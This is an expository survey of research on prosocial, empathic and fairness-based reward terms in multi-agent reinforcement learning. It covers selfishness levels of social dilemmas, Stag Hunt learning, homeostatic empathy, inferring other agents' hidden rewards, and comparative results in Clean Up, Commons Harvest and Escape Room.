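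A larger group lowers the selfishness level in some games and raises it in others. In a dilemma where each cooperator gives up 1 point to give every other player 2 points, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a level of 1 for two players and 1/7 for five, because the same sacrifice helps more players. In a public goods game where each player receives an equal share of double the total contributions, the level is 0 for two players, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what it put in.

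Some games, including the tragedy of the commons, have an infinite level. Suppose two users of a shared resource each choose an amount, and each earns that amount multiplied by one minus their total use. Their combined payoff is highest when they use half the resource between them. If one of them then uses slightly more, that user gains and the combined payoff barely falls. The ratio of the user's gain to the group's loss grows without limit as the extra use shrinks. The group's loss can still be small in a game with an infinite level. In this example, two selfish users reach 89% of the best total, and two users with w = 0.9 come within 0.1% of it.

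A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since the definition requires only that at least one equilibrium be optimal. If T is 4, R is 3, mutual defection pays 2 and S is 0, the level is 1/2. At that share, if both players defect, neither gains by switching to cooperation, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, work out when this happens. If S is zero, the added share turns the game into a Stag Hunt whenever mutual defection pays more than T − R.

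They also extend the measure to two-player sequential dilemmas. Their method identifies critical states, in which the expected returns of cooperative and defecting policies form a social dilemma. It calculates a selfishness level for each one and uses the highest as the level for the whole game, so a single state that allows severe exploitation can determine that level.

Clean Up and Commons Harvest were too complex for this calculation, so Roesch and colleagues set a by hand. Averaged over five runs, a = 100 noticeably raised the collective return in both games. But a = 100 is equivalent to w = 0.99, so the agents were almost utilitarian, and the experiment did not establish the games' actual selfishness levels. Setting a this high also made the rewards far larger, which can itself change how a neural network learns. The full version, *Selfishness Level Induces Cooperation in Sequential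 Social Dilemmas*, describes this analysis as exploratory.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) instead estimates a related figure, the self-interest level, by training agents. This is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep and still resolve the dilemma by exchanging the rest. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 2/3, because each player has to give the other a third. A high self-interest level therefore means that the dilemma is easy to resolve, the opposite of a high selfishness level.

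### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of zero, but selfish learners often converge to the worse equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) show in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that an empathic weight can also help agents reach the better equilibrium here, even if only one of the two has it. They use the convex mix and call an agent with v = 1/2 fully prosocial.

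Suppose two agents who hunt together earn 2 each, foraging for mushrooms earns 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone earns 0. Each agent estimates the probability p that its partner will hunt and updates it after every round. A selfish agent hunts if 2p is at least 1, so its threshold is p = 1/2. If both agents start with p = 0.4, both forage, each sees the other foraging, and their estimates fall further.

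A prosocial agent values every outcome at the average of the two agents' payoffs. Foraging while its partner hunts is worth 0.5 to it, because the partner gets nothing. Averaging lowers its threshold for hunting to 1/4, so at p = 0.4 it hunts. Its selfish partner forages at first, but the partner's p rises as it sees the prosocial agent hunt, while the prosocial agent's p falls as it sees the partner forage. The partner's p must rise by 0.1 before it starts hunting, and the prosocial agent's would have to fall by 0.15 before it stopped. If both beliefs move at the same speed, both agents end up hunting.

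One prosocial agent isn't always enough: if both agents start with a belief of 0.3, the prosocial one stops hunting before its partner starts. When the agents have equal starting beliefs and learning speeds, they reach the better equilibrium from any belief above 0.5 if both are selfish, above 0.375 if one is prosocial and above 0.25 if both are. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in general, the range of starting points leading to joint hunting grows with either agent's weight. If one agent's weight v is above some threshold, that agent alone is enough to produce joint hunting from any starting point between the extremes. The threshold is 1/3 in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, but 1 in the example above, where only a completely selfless agent would always hunt.

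The selfish partner follows because both agents rank the two equilibria in the same order. The prosocial agent also gets more game reward from joint hunting than from joint foraging. So a designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's return can have a reason to make it prosocial. Stag Hunts are therefore an exception to the objection that a self-interested agent has no good reason to adopt such a reward.

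When pairs of learning agents played the matrix Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. In groups of five, the result depended on who interacted with whom:

- **Star network:** Four agents played only with a fifth in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt.
- **Fully connected network:** A single prosocial agent had little influence.
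- **Weak-link game:** Each agent paid for its own effort, but the group's benefit depended on whoever made the least. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

The weak-link result makes sense because an agent that works harder than the others helps nobody until they all do the same. Putting weight on the other agents' rewards therefore gives it no reason to increase its effort before they do.

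Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested games played over many steps. In one, two agents on a 5 by 5 grid could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait for it to mature, after which picking it gave both agents 2 points. A single prosocial agent helped in this game because agents exploring at random often came across mature plants and learned that waiting earned more points.

Making only one agent prosocial helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag moved towards the nearest agent. During early exploration, that agent tended to step on the stag alone and lose points, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid the stag. When both were prosocial, each had a reason to join its partner at the stag and keep its partner from losing points.

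The argument also assumes that the partner can learn to hunt. If it can't, the agent does better by being selfish, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma a partner may exploit the agent's generosity. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping v at or below 1/2, so that the agent gives up its own reward only when the total rises. With a higher v, it may give up 3 points so that its partner can gain 2.

### Knowing about distress and sharing it

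An agent can know how another agent is doing without having any reason to help it. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) separate this knowledge from the motive to help, using homeostatic agents, whose goal is to keep their own energy at a healthy level. An agent's drive, D, increases as its energy moves away from that level. At each step, the agent receives a reward proportional to the decrease in D since the previous step.

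In the simplest environment, one agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy drops to low with probability 0.1, and it stays low until the agent eats. The possessor either eats or passes the food to its partner at every step. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. For two of them, the total drive was the possessor's own drive plus half of its partner's: D = D_possessor + 0.5·D_partner.

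| Condition | Sees partner's energy | Shares partner's drive | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food, and episodes stay short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, needed or not, and both survive for long |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when it is needed, and both survive for long |

Sharing the partner's drive made the possessor help, and seeing the partner's energy made the help better timed. Knowledge alone achieved nothing.

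The same pattern appeared in two larger environments. In one, the possessor had to carry food from one end of a row of five cells to its partner at the other. In the other environment, both agents moved around an open field, where accidents occasionally left one of them unable to move until the other brought food. When the possessor in the row of cells had to infer its partner's energy from outward signs, episodes lasted about 350 steps with cognitive empathy, 2,150 with affective empathy and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both.

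The reward formula largely explains why cognitive empathy failed. The possessor's rewards come from changes in its drive, and over an episode they add up to roughly its starting drive minus its final drive. Living longer earns it nothing extra, so it has no selfish reason to feed its partner, even though the episode ends if the partner starves. An agent that earned a reward for every step it survived would have a selfish reason to share, and knowing its partner's energy might then be enough for it to do so.

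Because the reward is proportional to the fall in drive, affective empathy amounts to an empathic weight of w = 0.5. This weight applies to reductions in drive rather than to apples or points. In the larger environments, the drive is the square of the distance from the ideal energy level, so affective empathy takes account of need. A meal that raises a partner from 0.8 below the ideal level to 0.7 below reduces its drive by 0.15, while the same meal reduces it by only 0.03 if the partner starts at 0.2 below. The possessor therefore gets five times as much empathic reward for feeding the hungrier partner.

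### A guilt term fitted to human choices

Designers usually choose an empathic weight by hand or by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimate the weight on a guilt penalty from human data. Their agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely results, for themselves and a partner. If the decider picks the lottery, chance determines each agent's result separately, and the decider learns from

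$$u_d = r_d - g\,\max(0,\; EV - r_p)$$

where r_d and r_p are the payoffs of the decider and its partner, EV is the average payoff of the lottery, and g is the guilt coefficient. The decider loses reward when its gamble leaves the partner with less than the average, but gains nothing when the partner does well.

An ordinary empathic weight w would not change the decider's choice between the lottery and the safe option in this game. Both options offer the partner the same prospects as the decider, so counting the partner's average payoff multiplies the value of each by 1 + w. The guilt penalty makes the decider cautious because it counts only bad results. The lottery's results typically lie 15 points above or below its average, so the expected penalty is about 7.5g. At g = 1.118, the lottery has to average about 8.4 points more than the safe option to be worth taking.

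The value 1.118 comes from data on 40 people who made similar choices in a brain scanner and rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a participant's happiness fell after a partner's bad result, both when the participant had chosen the lottery and when the partner had. They used the difference between the two falls, 1.118 points, as the coefficient, then trained agents with this value and three others.

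| Guilt coefficient | Safe choices | Guilt penalty per episode | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 0 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 2.15 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 3.11 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 2.86 | 18.4 |

The fitted coefficient came closest to matching people, who made the safe choice 48.4% of the time when a partner was affected. It also produced a smaller total penalty than a coefficient of 1, because the agents gambled less often. The agents without guilt had the highest total return, even though they matched people's choices less closely.

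The match is weak evidence for the method. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with strong guilt, no guilt or the opposite of guilt (p = 0.44). The coefficient is also measured in happiness points per bad result, but the formula applies it to payoff points, and nothing in the data connects the two units. Safe choices rose with every increase in the coefficient, so a slightly higher value might have matched people better. Mehta and Shah trained each version with only one random seed, so the small gap in results between coefficients of 1 and 1.118 is hard to interpret.

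### Who bears the cost

Additive weights don't account for how the burden of cooperation is shared among agents. If an agent gives all the others the same weight w, moving a point from one of them to another leaves its total reward unchanged, because the gain and loss of w cancel. At w = 1, moving a point between the agent itself and anyone else also leaves its total reward unchanged.

In two-player Escape Room, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can gain 10 by leaving through a door. If each agent adds w times the other's reward to its own, the puller gets 10w − 1 and the agent at the door gets 10 − w. Pulling for a partner at the door is therefore worthwhile when w is above 0.1. When w is below 1, the agent at the door gets more than the puller, so each agent would rather leave the lever to the other, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. When w is above 1, both prefer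 to pull, and nobody goes through the door. When w is exactly 1, neither agent prefers one role over the other, and the same one can end up pulling in every episode.

Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive settings in their games often left one agent with almost nothing. Raising the weight on other agents' outcomes can't correct this, because it makes the group's total more important without making its distribution matter. A curved measure of each agent's outcome, such as the squared drive of the homeostatic agents, can correct it. If one partner is 0.8 below its ideal energy and another is at the ideal level, their combined drive is 0.64. If both are 0.4 below, it is only 0.32, so an agent that shares their drives prefers to spread the shortage between them.

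## Estimating how others fare when their rewards are hidden

Empathic weights and most fairness terms take other agents' rewards as inputs. A simulator can easily provide these because it computes every agent's reward. Elsewhere, rewards are usually private. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, who have no reason to share their cars' objectives. Agents that learned to cooperate by reading each other's rewards may therefore be of little use outside the simulator.

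An agent that cannot see others' rewards can often still see where they are, what they do and what happens to them. It can assume that they receive the reward it would receive in their place, which is called projection, but this fails when agents want different things. It can also use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from their choices what they seem to want. This allows for differences between agents, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

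### Swapping places with the other agent

An early algorithm of the projecting kind is Empathic Deep Q-Learning, which Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based loosely on the golden rule. The agent trains two neural networks. One estimates ordinary selfish values, Q(s, a). The other estimates Q_emp(s, a), which the agent uses to choose its actions. After each action, the agent does the following:

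1. It updates Q from its own reward r, as in standard Q-learning.
2. It constructs a version of the new state s′ in which it and the other agent have swapped places. Call this state z′.
3. It finds the highest value that Q gives to any action in z′, and treats this as the other agent's prospects.
4. It moves Q_emp(s, a) towards a weighted average of its own prospects and the other agent's:

$$\sigma\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,] + (1-\sigma)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a')$$

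The selfishness σ runs from 0 to 1. At σ = 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at σ = 0 it considers only the other agent.

Both parts of the average use the selfish values Q, so the agent evaluates each action as if it would act selfishly from the next step on. This is enough to avoid a collision, but the agent assigns little value to help that takes many steps, such as crossing a map to open a door, because a selfish agent would never finish helping.

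In one test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned 1 for every step it kept working, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed robot's episode ended, and a harmed cat left the grid. A selfish robot had a reason to harm the cat because the cat was the only danger to it. But when the robot was about to run into the cat, swapping their places gave a state in which the cat was about to run into the robot, and the robot had learned that such states were bad. Robots with a lower σ harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for less time, but eventually found ways to survive without harming it.

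In the other test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1 to it, and each further one was worth 0.1 less. A robot with four batteries would therefore gain 0.6 from a fifth, while a human with none would gain 1 from a first. The split was most equal at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand, and the robot could construct the cat's surroundings even when it couldn't see the cat. The cat and the human moved at random, so their behaviour did not show what they wanted and could not be used to check the robot's estimates.

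### Inferring wants from behaviour

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped the assumption that the other agent has the same values. Their learning agent shares a game with an independent agent that follows a fixed policy. It trains a network to predict the independent agent's actions and treats the network's scores as that agent's Q-values. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from a Q-value recovers the reward:

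$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The method then expresses these rewards as weights on a known list of events, such as eating a pellet or being killed. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the units of the rewards, so the method rescales the weights to have the same total size as the learning agent's own weights.

The agent learns from σr + (1 − σ)r̂, where r is its own reward and r̂ the inferred one. Unlike in Empathic Deep Q-Learning, σ changes with the situation:

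$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\rho}}$$

Here ρ is the independent agent's expected future return minus the learning agent's own, divided by the largest gap that any available action could have produced, so it should lie between −1 and 1. If the independent agent has better prospects, σ rises above one half and the learning agent becomes more selfish, whereas if its prospects are worse, the learning agent gives it more weight. The constant c controls how strongly the learning agent reacts to the difference. This weighting resembles inequity aversion, except that the weight on the other agent never becomes negative.

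The main test was a version of Pacman in which the learning agent earned 10 for each pellet, 100 for winning and 50 for harming the ghost, and lost 500 if the ghost killed it. With c = 1, σ averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. If Pacman's own reward counts as 1, these correspond to empathic weights of 2.7 and 0.16. (By the formula, σ can't exceed 0.73 at c = 1, so the agent's model of what would happen next was probably inaccurate when Pacman was about to die.)

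Sympathetic Pacmen harmed the ghost less often than selfish ones and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that the sympathetic Pacmen had a simpler policy to learn, since they could avoid the ghost at all times instead of hunting it after eating a power pellet. In another game, the learning agent gave up 1 point to open a door for an independent agent that couldn't open it. It opened the door less often when only one of that agent's pellets was behind it, because the benefit came later.

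The inferred rewards were less convincing than the behaviour. On the smallest Pacman map, the ghost's inferred reward was a reasonable −290 for being harmed, but it was also −257 for every ordinary step. The inferred reward for killing Pacman was only 28, although the ghost's program made it pursue that goal 80% of the time.

### Translating the other agent's situation

A method can also combine projection and inference. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2024) assumes that agents may want different things, but that for everything one agent values, there is something the other values about as much.

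A preprint of *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with an agent that seeks green pellets and watches another that seeks red ones. The other agent moves left towards a red pellet. In the same position, the watching agent would move down towards a green one. EMOTE trains an "imagination network" to alter the picture, here by swapping the two colours, so that the watching agent would also move left. EMOTE then takes the value that the watching agent's own Q-network gives to moving left in the altered picture as an estimate of what the move is worth to the other agent.

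Training penalises the imagination network for pictures in which the watching agent would act differently from the other agent. It also penalises unnecessary changes, such as altering walls. The subtraction formula above then turns the values into rewards on the same scale as the agent's own. People can inspect the altered pictures to see which goals the agent has attributed to the other.

Senadeera and colleagues replaced the sympathy framework's original inference method with EMOTE. The table shows average rates from two of the four games. In one, the learning agent could open a door to one of the other agent's pellets. In the other, the two agents could harm each other.

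| | Selfish | Original sympathy agent | EMOTE, altering cells | EMOTE, altering the whole image | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Other agent harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Own task completed in the harm game | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

EMOTE agents were more considerate than the original sympathy agents and completed their own task more often. The original method inferred a large reward for opening the door in one layout and a slightly negative one in another, while EMOTE inferred similar rewards in both.

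However, agents with the hand-written swap opened the door half as often as EMOTE agents, even though the swap exchanged the pellet colours correctly and hid the door's button, which the other agent couldn't use. EMOTE's pictures sometimes turned the button into a pellet, because the other agent kept heading towards the door behind it. Some of the extra help may therefore have come from EMOTE wrongly treating the button as a reward for the other agent.

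### Using one's own rewards as training data

An agent can also learn from its own experience to recognise how another is doing. Yoshida and Man's homeostatic agents try to keep their energy at a healthy level, and the same fixed function turns each agent's energy level into an expression of five numbers. The agent with the food observes its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression. In the row of cells, for agents that saw their partner's expression and shared its drive, training the decoder more than doubled the length of episodes.

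The self-referenced method of Mohamed and colleagues, published in October 2026, applies this idea to rewards. Agent i trains a model f_i to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. It then applies the model to agent j:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j,\, a_j,\, o_j')$$

Here o_j is what agent j observes, a_j is its action and o_j′ is its next observation. The result is the reward that agent i would expect in j's place. Each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so an apple directly ahead looks the same to both agents. If the game rewards all agents for the same events, the model can estimate j's actual reward.

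Agent i can then use the estimates in any existing empathic or fairness term. The term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns. Agents keep up to 2,048 of their own rewarded experiences for retraining. Without these, an agent that spent all its time cleaning the river might forget how to recognise the reward for an apple.

During training, the method needs every other agent's observations and actions, though not their rewards. Rival car makers might be as reluctant to share their cameras' output as their objectives. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

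An estimate of another agent's reward can be right on average and still make a fairness term wrong. Suppose an event gives the other agent 0 or 2 points with equal probability, and the observer can't see which. The model predicts 1. An inequity-averse observer that has 1 point will calculate no inequality, although the true gap is always 1.

**The look-ahead.** The trace used for inequity aversion underrates an agent that has just been cleaning, so Mohamed and colleagues add an estimate of its future rewards:

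$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j')$$

Here e_ij is the trace of j's estimated rewards, and V_i is agent i's critic, the network that predicts i's future return from i's observations. The fraction puts the trace and the predicted return on the same scale. For example, with γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.9, a steady reward of 0.1 per step produces a trace of 1 and a predicted return of 10. The fraction is 0.1, which scales the predicted return down to 1.

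In the earlier example, one agent had eaten three apples while its partner cleaned, and it led by 2.71. Suppose the agent's critic assigns a value of 10 to the agent's position and 30 to the cleaner's. The look-ahead then adds 0.99 to the agent's side and 2.97 to the cleaner's, which shrinks the lead to 0.73. The agent now has much less reason to stop eating. The look-ahead also helps in Escape Room, where agents that have never left through the door have had no reward for leaving that they could learn from. The critic can still value some positions above others, so the added term can still differ between positions.

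**Changing the reward or the update.** Self-Referenced Reward (SRR) uses the estimates to add the empathic or fairness term to the agent's reward, as in earlier methods. Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA) leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates to change how the agent updates its policy.

PPO compares an agent's own results with what its critic expected. SRA also considers whether things went better than expected for the other agents at the same moment. For agent j, this "cross score" is built from

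$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o_j') - V_i(o_j)$$

Suppose agent i strips a patch of apples, and its critic's value for agent j's position falls from 5 to 4. If j earns nothing in that step and γ is 0.99, the score for j is 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −1.04. With an empathic weight, agent i puts all the scores on a common scale, then adds the weighted average of the others' scores to its own. The update therefore gives agent i less credit for stripping the patch, although its own reward is unchanged.

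Inequity aversion does not work well under SRA. Under SRR, being ahead reduces the agent's reward, so the agent can learn to avoid it. Under SRA, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, without penalizing the lead itself. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that terms that compare agents belong in the reward, while purely benevolent terms are safer in the policy update. When agents could see the whole map, the best self-referenced learners outperformed plain PPO in all three games.

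### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues also limited each agent's view to the 15 by 15 cells around it, then retuned and retrained all the learners. In Clean Up, SRA agents with an empathic weight gathered about 1,280 apples, roughly as many as with a full view. With a memory of past observations, they gathered 1,725. Agents with an empathic weight on true rewards gathered more, about 1,900 without memory and 2,196 with it, but their poorest agent got nothing. In Commons Harvest, the SRA agents without memory gathered 646 apples, while plain PPO agents gathered 187.

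The inequity-averse SRR agents without memory stopped producing altogether in Clean Up. The correlation between estimated and true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99, so poor reward estimates were not the reason. The table shows how many apples agents gathered with and without the look-ahead.

| Inequity-averse agents using | With look-ahead | Without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 0 | 111 |
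| True rewards | 0 | 573 |

The look-ahead ruined cooperation even when agents knew the true rewards. The look-ahead relies on the critic to judge another agent's position from a small window, which may show a part of the map that the critic has never learned to value. The agent then reacts to a lead that doesn't exist. SRA uses the same critic, but the critic's errors only make the credit for each action less precise.

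Removing the look-ahead restored only a little of the lost production. The agents with true rewards had settings chosen for use without the look-ahead, while the others kept settings chosen for use with it, so the gap between 111 and 573 doesn't measure the loss from estimating rewards.

### When other agents want different things

An agent that projects its own values onto others can harm them when it tries to help. Suppose each apple eaten gives agent A a reward of 1 but makes agent B ill, for a reward of −1. If A projects its own values onto B, it counts every apple that B eats as a gain of 1. Increasing A's empathic weight then makes it more willing to give B its own apples, which make B ill.

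Mohamed and colleagues tested a much milder difference in a version of Clean Up where two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple and the others earned 1. Self-referenced agents could not detect this difference, because each assumed an apple was worth as much to the others as to itself. The poorest agent still scored higher with self-referenced agents than with agents that read the true rewards, earning 101 points against 1 under a plain empathic weight and 224 against 117 under inequity aversion.

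This result doesn't show that projection is harmless, because even the agents that knew the true rewards didn't act on the difference between them. Under every method, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the rest and so earned about twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a proper test needs agents that would act on the difference if they could see it. All five agents also wanted apples, so no agent could mistake a harm for a benefit.

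If inequity-averse agents assume that others value apples as they do, they will tend to equalise apples rather than rewards. When everyone has eaten ten apples, an agent that gets 1 point per apple thinks everyone has 10 points, and an agent that gets 2 points per apple thinks everyone has 20, so neither sees any inequality. This is a mistake if fairness concerns how much agents value what they receive, rather than just what they receive.

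The table shows which differences each method can represent.

| Method | Different things wanted | Different strength of wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic Deep Q-Learning | No | No |
| Self-referenced rewards | No | No |
| EMOTE | Yes, if each has a counterpart among the agent's own wants | No |
| Sympathy-based agents | Yes, among the listed events | Only relative to the other agent's other wants |

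Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat does not. One of their suggestions is to project only negative rewards, since physical damage is bad for most bodies. This would protect the cat from collisions without giving the robot a reason to plug it in, but it would also give the robot no reason to help the cat. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own values and correct them by watching what others do.

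Any such correction has to deal with the fact that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that is worse when the observed agent cares about others. For example, a cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing onions or may want the colleague to succeed. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) analyse agents that add a weighted average of others' rewards to their own. They prove that watching a single group is not enough to determine what each agent wants for itself, even if the observer knows all the weights.

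Watching the same agents with different partners can resolve this. If the cook passes onions even to a colleague who has no use for them, concern for the colleague can't be the reason. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing each agent in two sufficiently different groups reveals its weight exactly and its own rewards up to a constant, if the agents play a noisy form of equilibrium. In randomly generated three-player games, where random guessing would give an error of 1, their best method estimated the weights with an error of 0.352 from one group and 0.024 from four, using the same total amount of data.

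They also tested an AI that acted on its inferences in a simulated kitchen. The AI watched three slightly antisocial cooks who worked in pairs, then replaced one of them. The researchers could set how much weight it gave to its partner's inferred rewards. When the AI had watched all three pairs, its partner did almost as well as with an AI that was given the true rewards. With a rival method that learned from only one pair, increasing the weight did not help the partner and sometimes left it worse off.

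## Experiments that compare the two kinds of reward

Most experiments in this field compare selfish agents with agents that have one added reward term. Few train empathic agents and fairness-minded agents in the same game with the same learning algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues published the most extensive comparison of this kind in October 2026. They mainly studied whether agents can cooperate without seeing one another's rewards, but they also trained agents that did see them.

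### Three games under one protocol

Every agent in the study was an independent PPO learner. In the main experiments, which are compared here, each agent could see the whole map. Five agents played Escape Room, five played Clean Up and seven played Commons Harvest. Plain learners received only the game reward. The others also received a term based on traces, which are fading sums of recent rewards. Empathic agents added a multiple of the other agents' average trace. Agents with a social value orientation added a weighted mix of their own trace and that average. Inequity-averse agents subtracted penalties for being behind or ahead of others. Only the inequity-averse term is about fairness, since the other two reward an agent when others gain.

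Mohamed and colleagues tested many settings for each kind of agent on three random seeds. They scored each setting by its mean result minus the standard deviation across seeds, which favours settings with consistent results. They selected the best settings separately for collective return and Nash welfare, then used them to train new agents on eight new seeds. The table shows the averages for the settings selected for collective return, with 95% confidence intervals for that measure. All the social agents in the table had access to the other agents' true rewards.

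| Game | Added term | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | None | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 4.95 | −0.25 |
| | Empathic weight | 17.0 ± 0 | 6.96 | −1 |
| | Social value orientation | 14.9 ± 5.0 | 6.72 | −0.88 |
| | Inequity aversion | 17.0 ± 0 | 6.96 | −1 |
| Clean Up | None | 248 ± 198 | 37 | 5 |
| | Empathic weight | 1,530 ± 289 | 70 | 0 |
| | Social value orientation | 1,405 ± 316 | 65 | 5 |
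| | Inequity aversion | 964 ± 107 | 178 | 96 |
| Commons Harvest | None | 211 ± 2 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| | Empathic weight | 657 ± 86 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| | Social value orientation | 744 ± 128 | 26.5 | 3.2 |
| | Inequity aversion | −1,935 ± 4,576 | 0.2 | −771 |

### Clean Up: eaters and cleaners

The empathic agents in Clean Up gathered nearly 60% more apples than the inequity-averse agents, but their poorest agent got none. The group had split into eaters and cleaners, with the richest agent eating a third of the apples and hardly cleaning while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. An agent that weights all the others' rewards equally has no reason to prevent this inequality. Choosing the settings by Nash welfare barely helped, as the poorest agent still averaged only 3 apples and the group's output fell to 1,159.

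The poorest of the inequity-averse agents got 96 apples, about half the group's average. The group produced less because a reward trace counts only past rewards, so an agent that has been cleaning looks poor.

If traces fade by 10% a step, as in the earlier example, and β exceeds 0.1, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more reward through the penalty for eating an apple than it gains from the apple. Consistent with this, agents with a strong penalty for being ahead harvested nothing on any tuning seed, so the tuning procedure selected a weak penalty.

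The look-ahead largely corrects the misjudgement of cleaners by adding each agent's predicted future return to its trace. Mohamed and colleagues used it with inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards, and it roughly doubled their output, to 1,353 apples. The poorest agent got 252 apples, close to the average of 271. Each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

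The agents with true rewards had no look-ahead in this test, and they produced 964 apples. When the agents with estimated rewards also had no look-ahead, they produced fewer, so the test doesn't show that estimated rewards work better than true ones.

The unequal split also depends on whether agents apply the empathic weight in the policy update or in the reward. When agents with estimated rewards applied it in the policy update, the group gathered 1,286 apples and the poorest agent got 83. When they applied it in the reward, the group gathered 1,512 and the poorest agent got nothing. The group that applied it in the policy update gathered more apples than the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, and its poorest agent got almost as many as theirs.

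### Commons Harvest: one rich agent or a fight

Agents with an empathic weight or a social value orientation learned restraint in Commons Harvest. On average, the empathic agents ate their apples at step 195 and the agents with a social value orientation at step 349, compared with step 46 for plain learners. But in the empathic group, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. The other six averaged about 16 each, roughly half of what members of a selfish group got.

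The inequity-averse agents' average of −1,935 is negative only because each hit from the beam lowers the group's score by 51 points. The confidence interval runs from about −6,500 to 2,600, so this average is a poor guide to a typical run. Eight runs would give about the same average and interval if one lost about 15,500 points and the other seven finished near zero. This fits Mohamed and colleagues' report that these agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Probably most of the groups almost stopped harvesting, while one fought, with about 300 hits per episode.

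Fights also occurred among agents without a fairness term. Agents that applied an empathic weight to estimated rewards averaged −1,604 ± 4,721, which again fits one disastrous run and an average of about 390 across the other seven.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control whose added term contained only the agent's own trace. It had the highest Nash welfare in the game (42.0), and its lowest individual return (31.2) was higher than any other method's. Its collective return was 302, compared with 211 for the plain learners. Changing the scale and timing of an agent's own reward can therefore improve results even when the added term doesn't include other agents' rewards. This matters most for social value orientation, whose term also includes the agent's own trace, so some of its gain over plain learners may have the same cause.

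### Escape Room: the same agents always pay

Agents trained with either kind of reward solved Escape Room. The empathic and inequity-averse groups reached the best possible total of 17 in every run. Groups with a social value orientation averaged 14.9, which corresponds to seven runs at 17 and one at zero.

In the successful groups, the same three agents gave up reward for the lever in every episode. Neither moral nor empathy-based rewards led the agents to take turns. The trace restarts with every episode, so even inequity-averse agents had no record of who had given up reward in earlier episodes.

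Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger, a running average of every agent's return across episodes. The ledger reduces an agent's gains when it has been ahead:

$$r_i - \kappa\,\frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}\,\max(r_i,\,0)$$

The term a_i is the agent's average lead over the others, counting a deficit as zero. The scale c_i is the absolute value of the agent's own average return plus the mean absolute value of the others' returns, and κ sets the strength of the reduction. If an agent has earned 10 per episode while one other agent earned 10 and three lost 1, its average lead is 8.25 and the scale is 13.25, so the fraction is 0.38. At κ = 1, leaving through the door is then worth 6.2 to the agent instead of 10.

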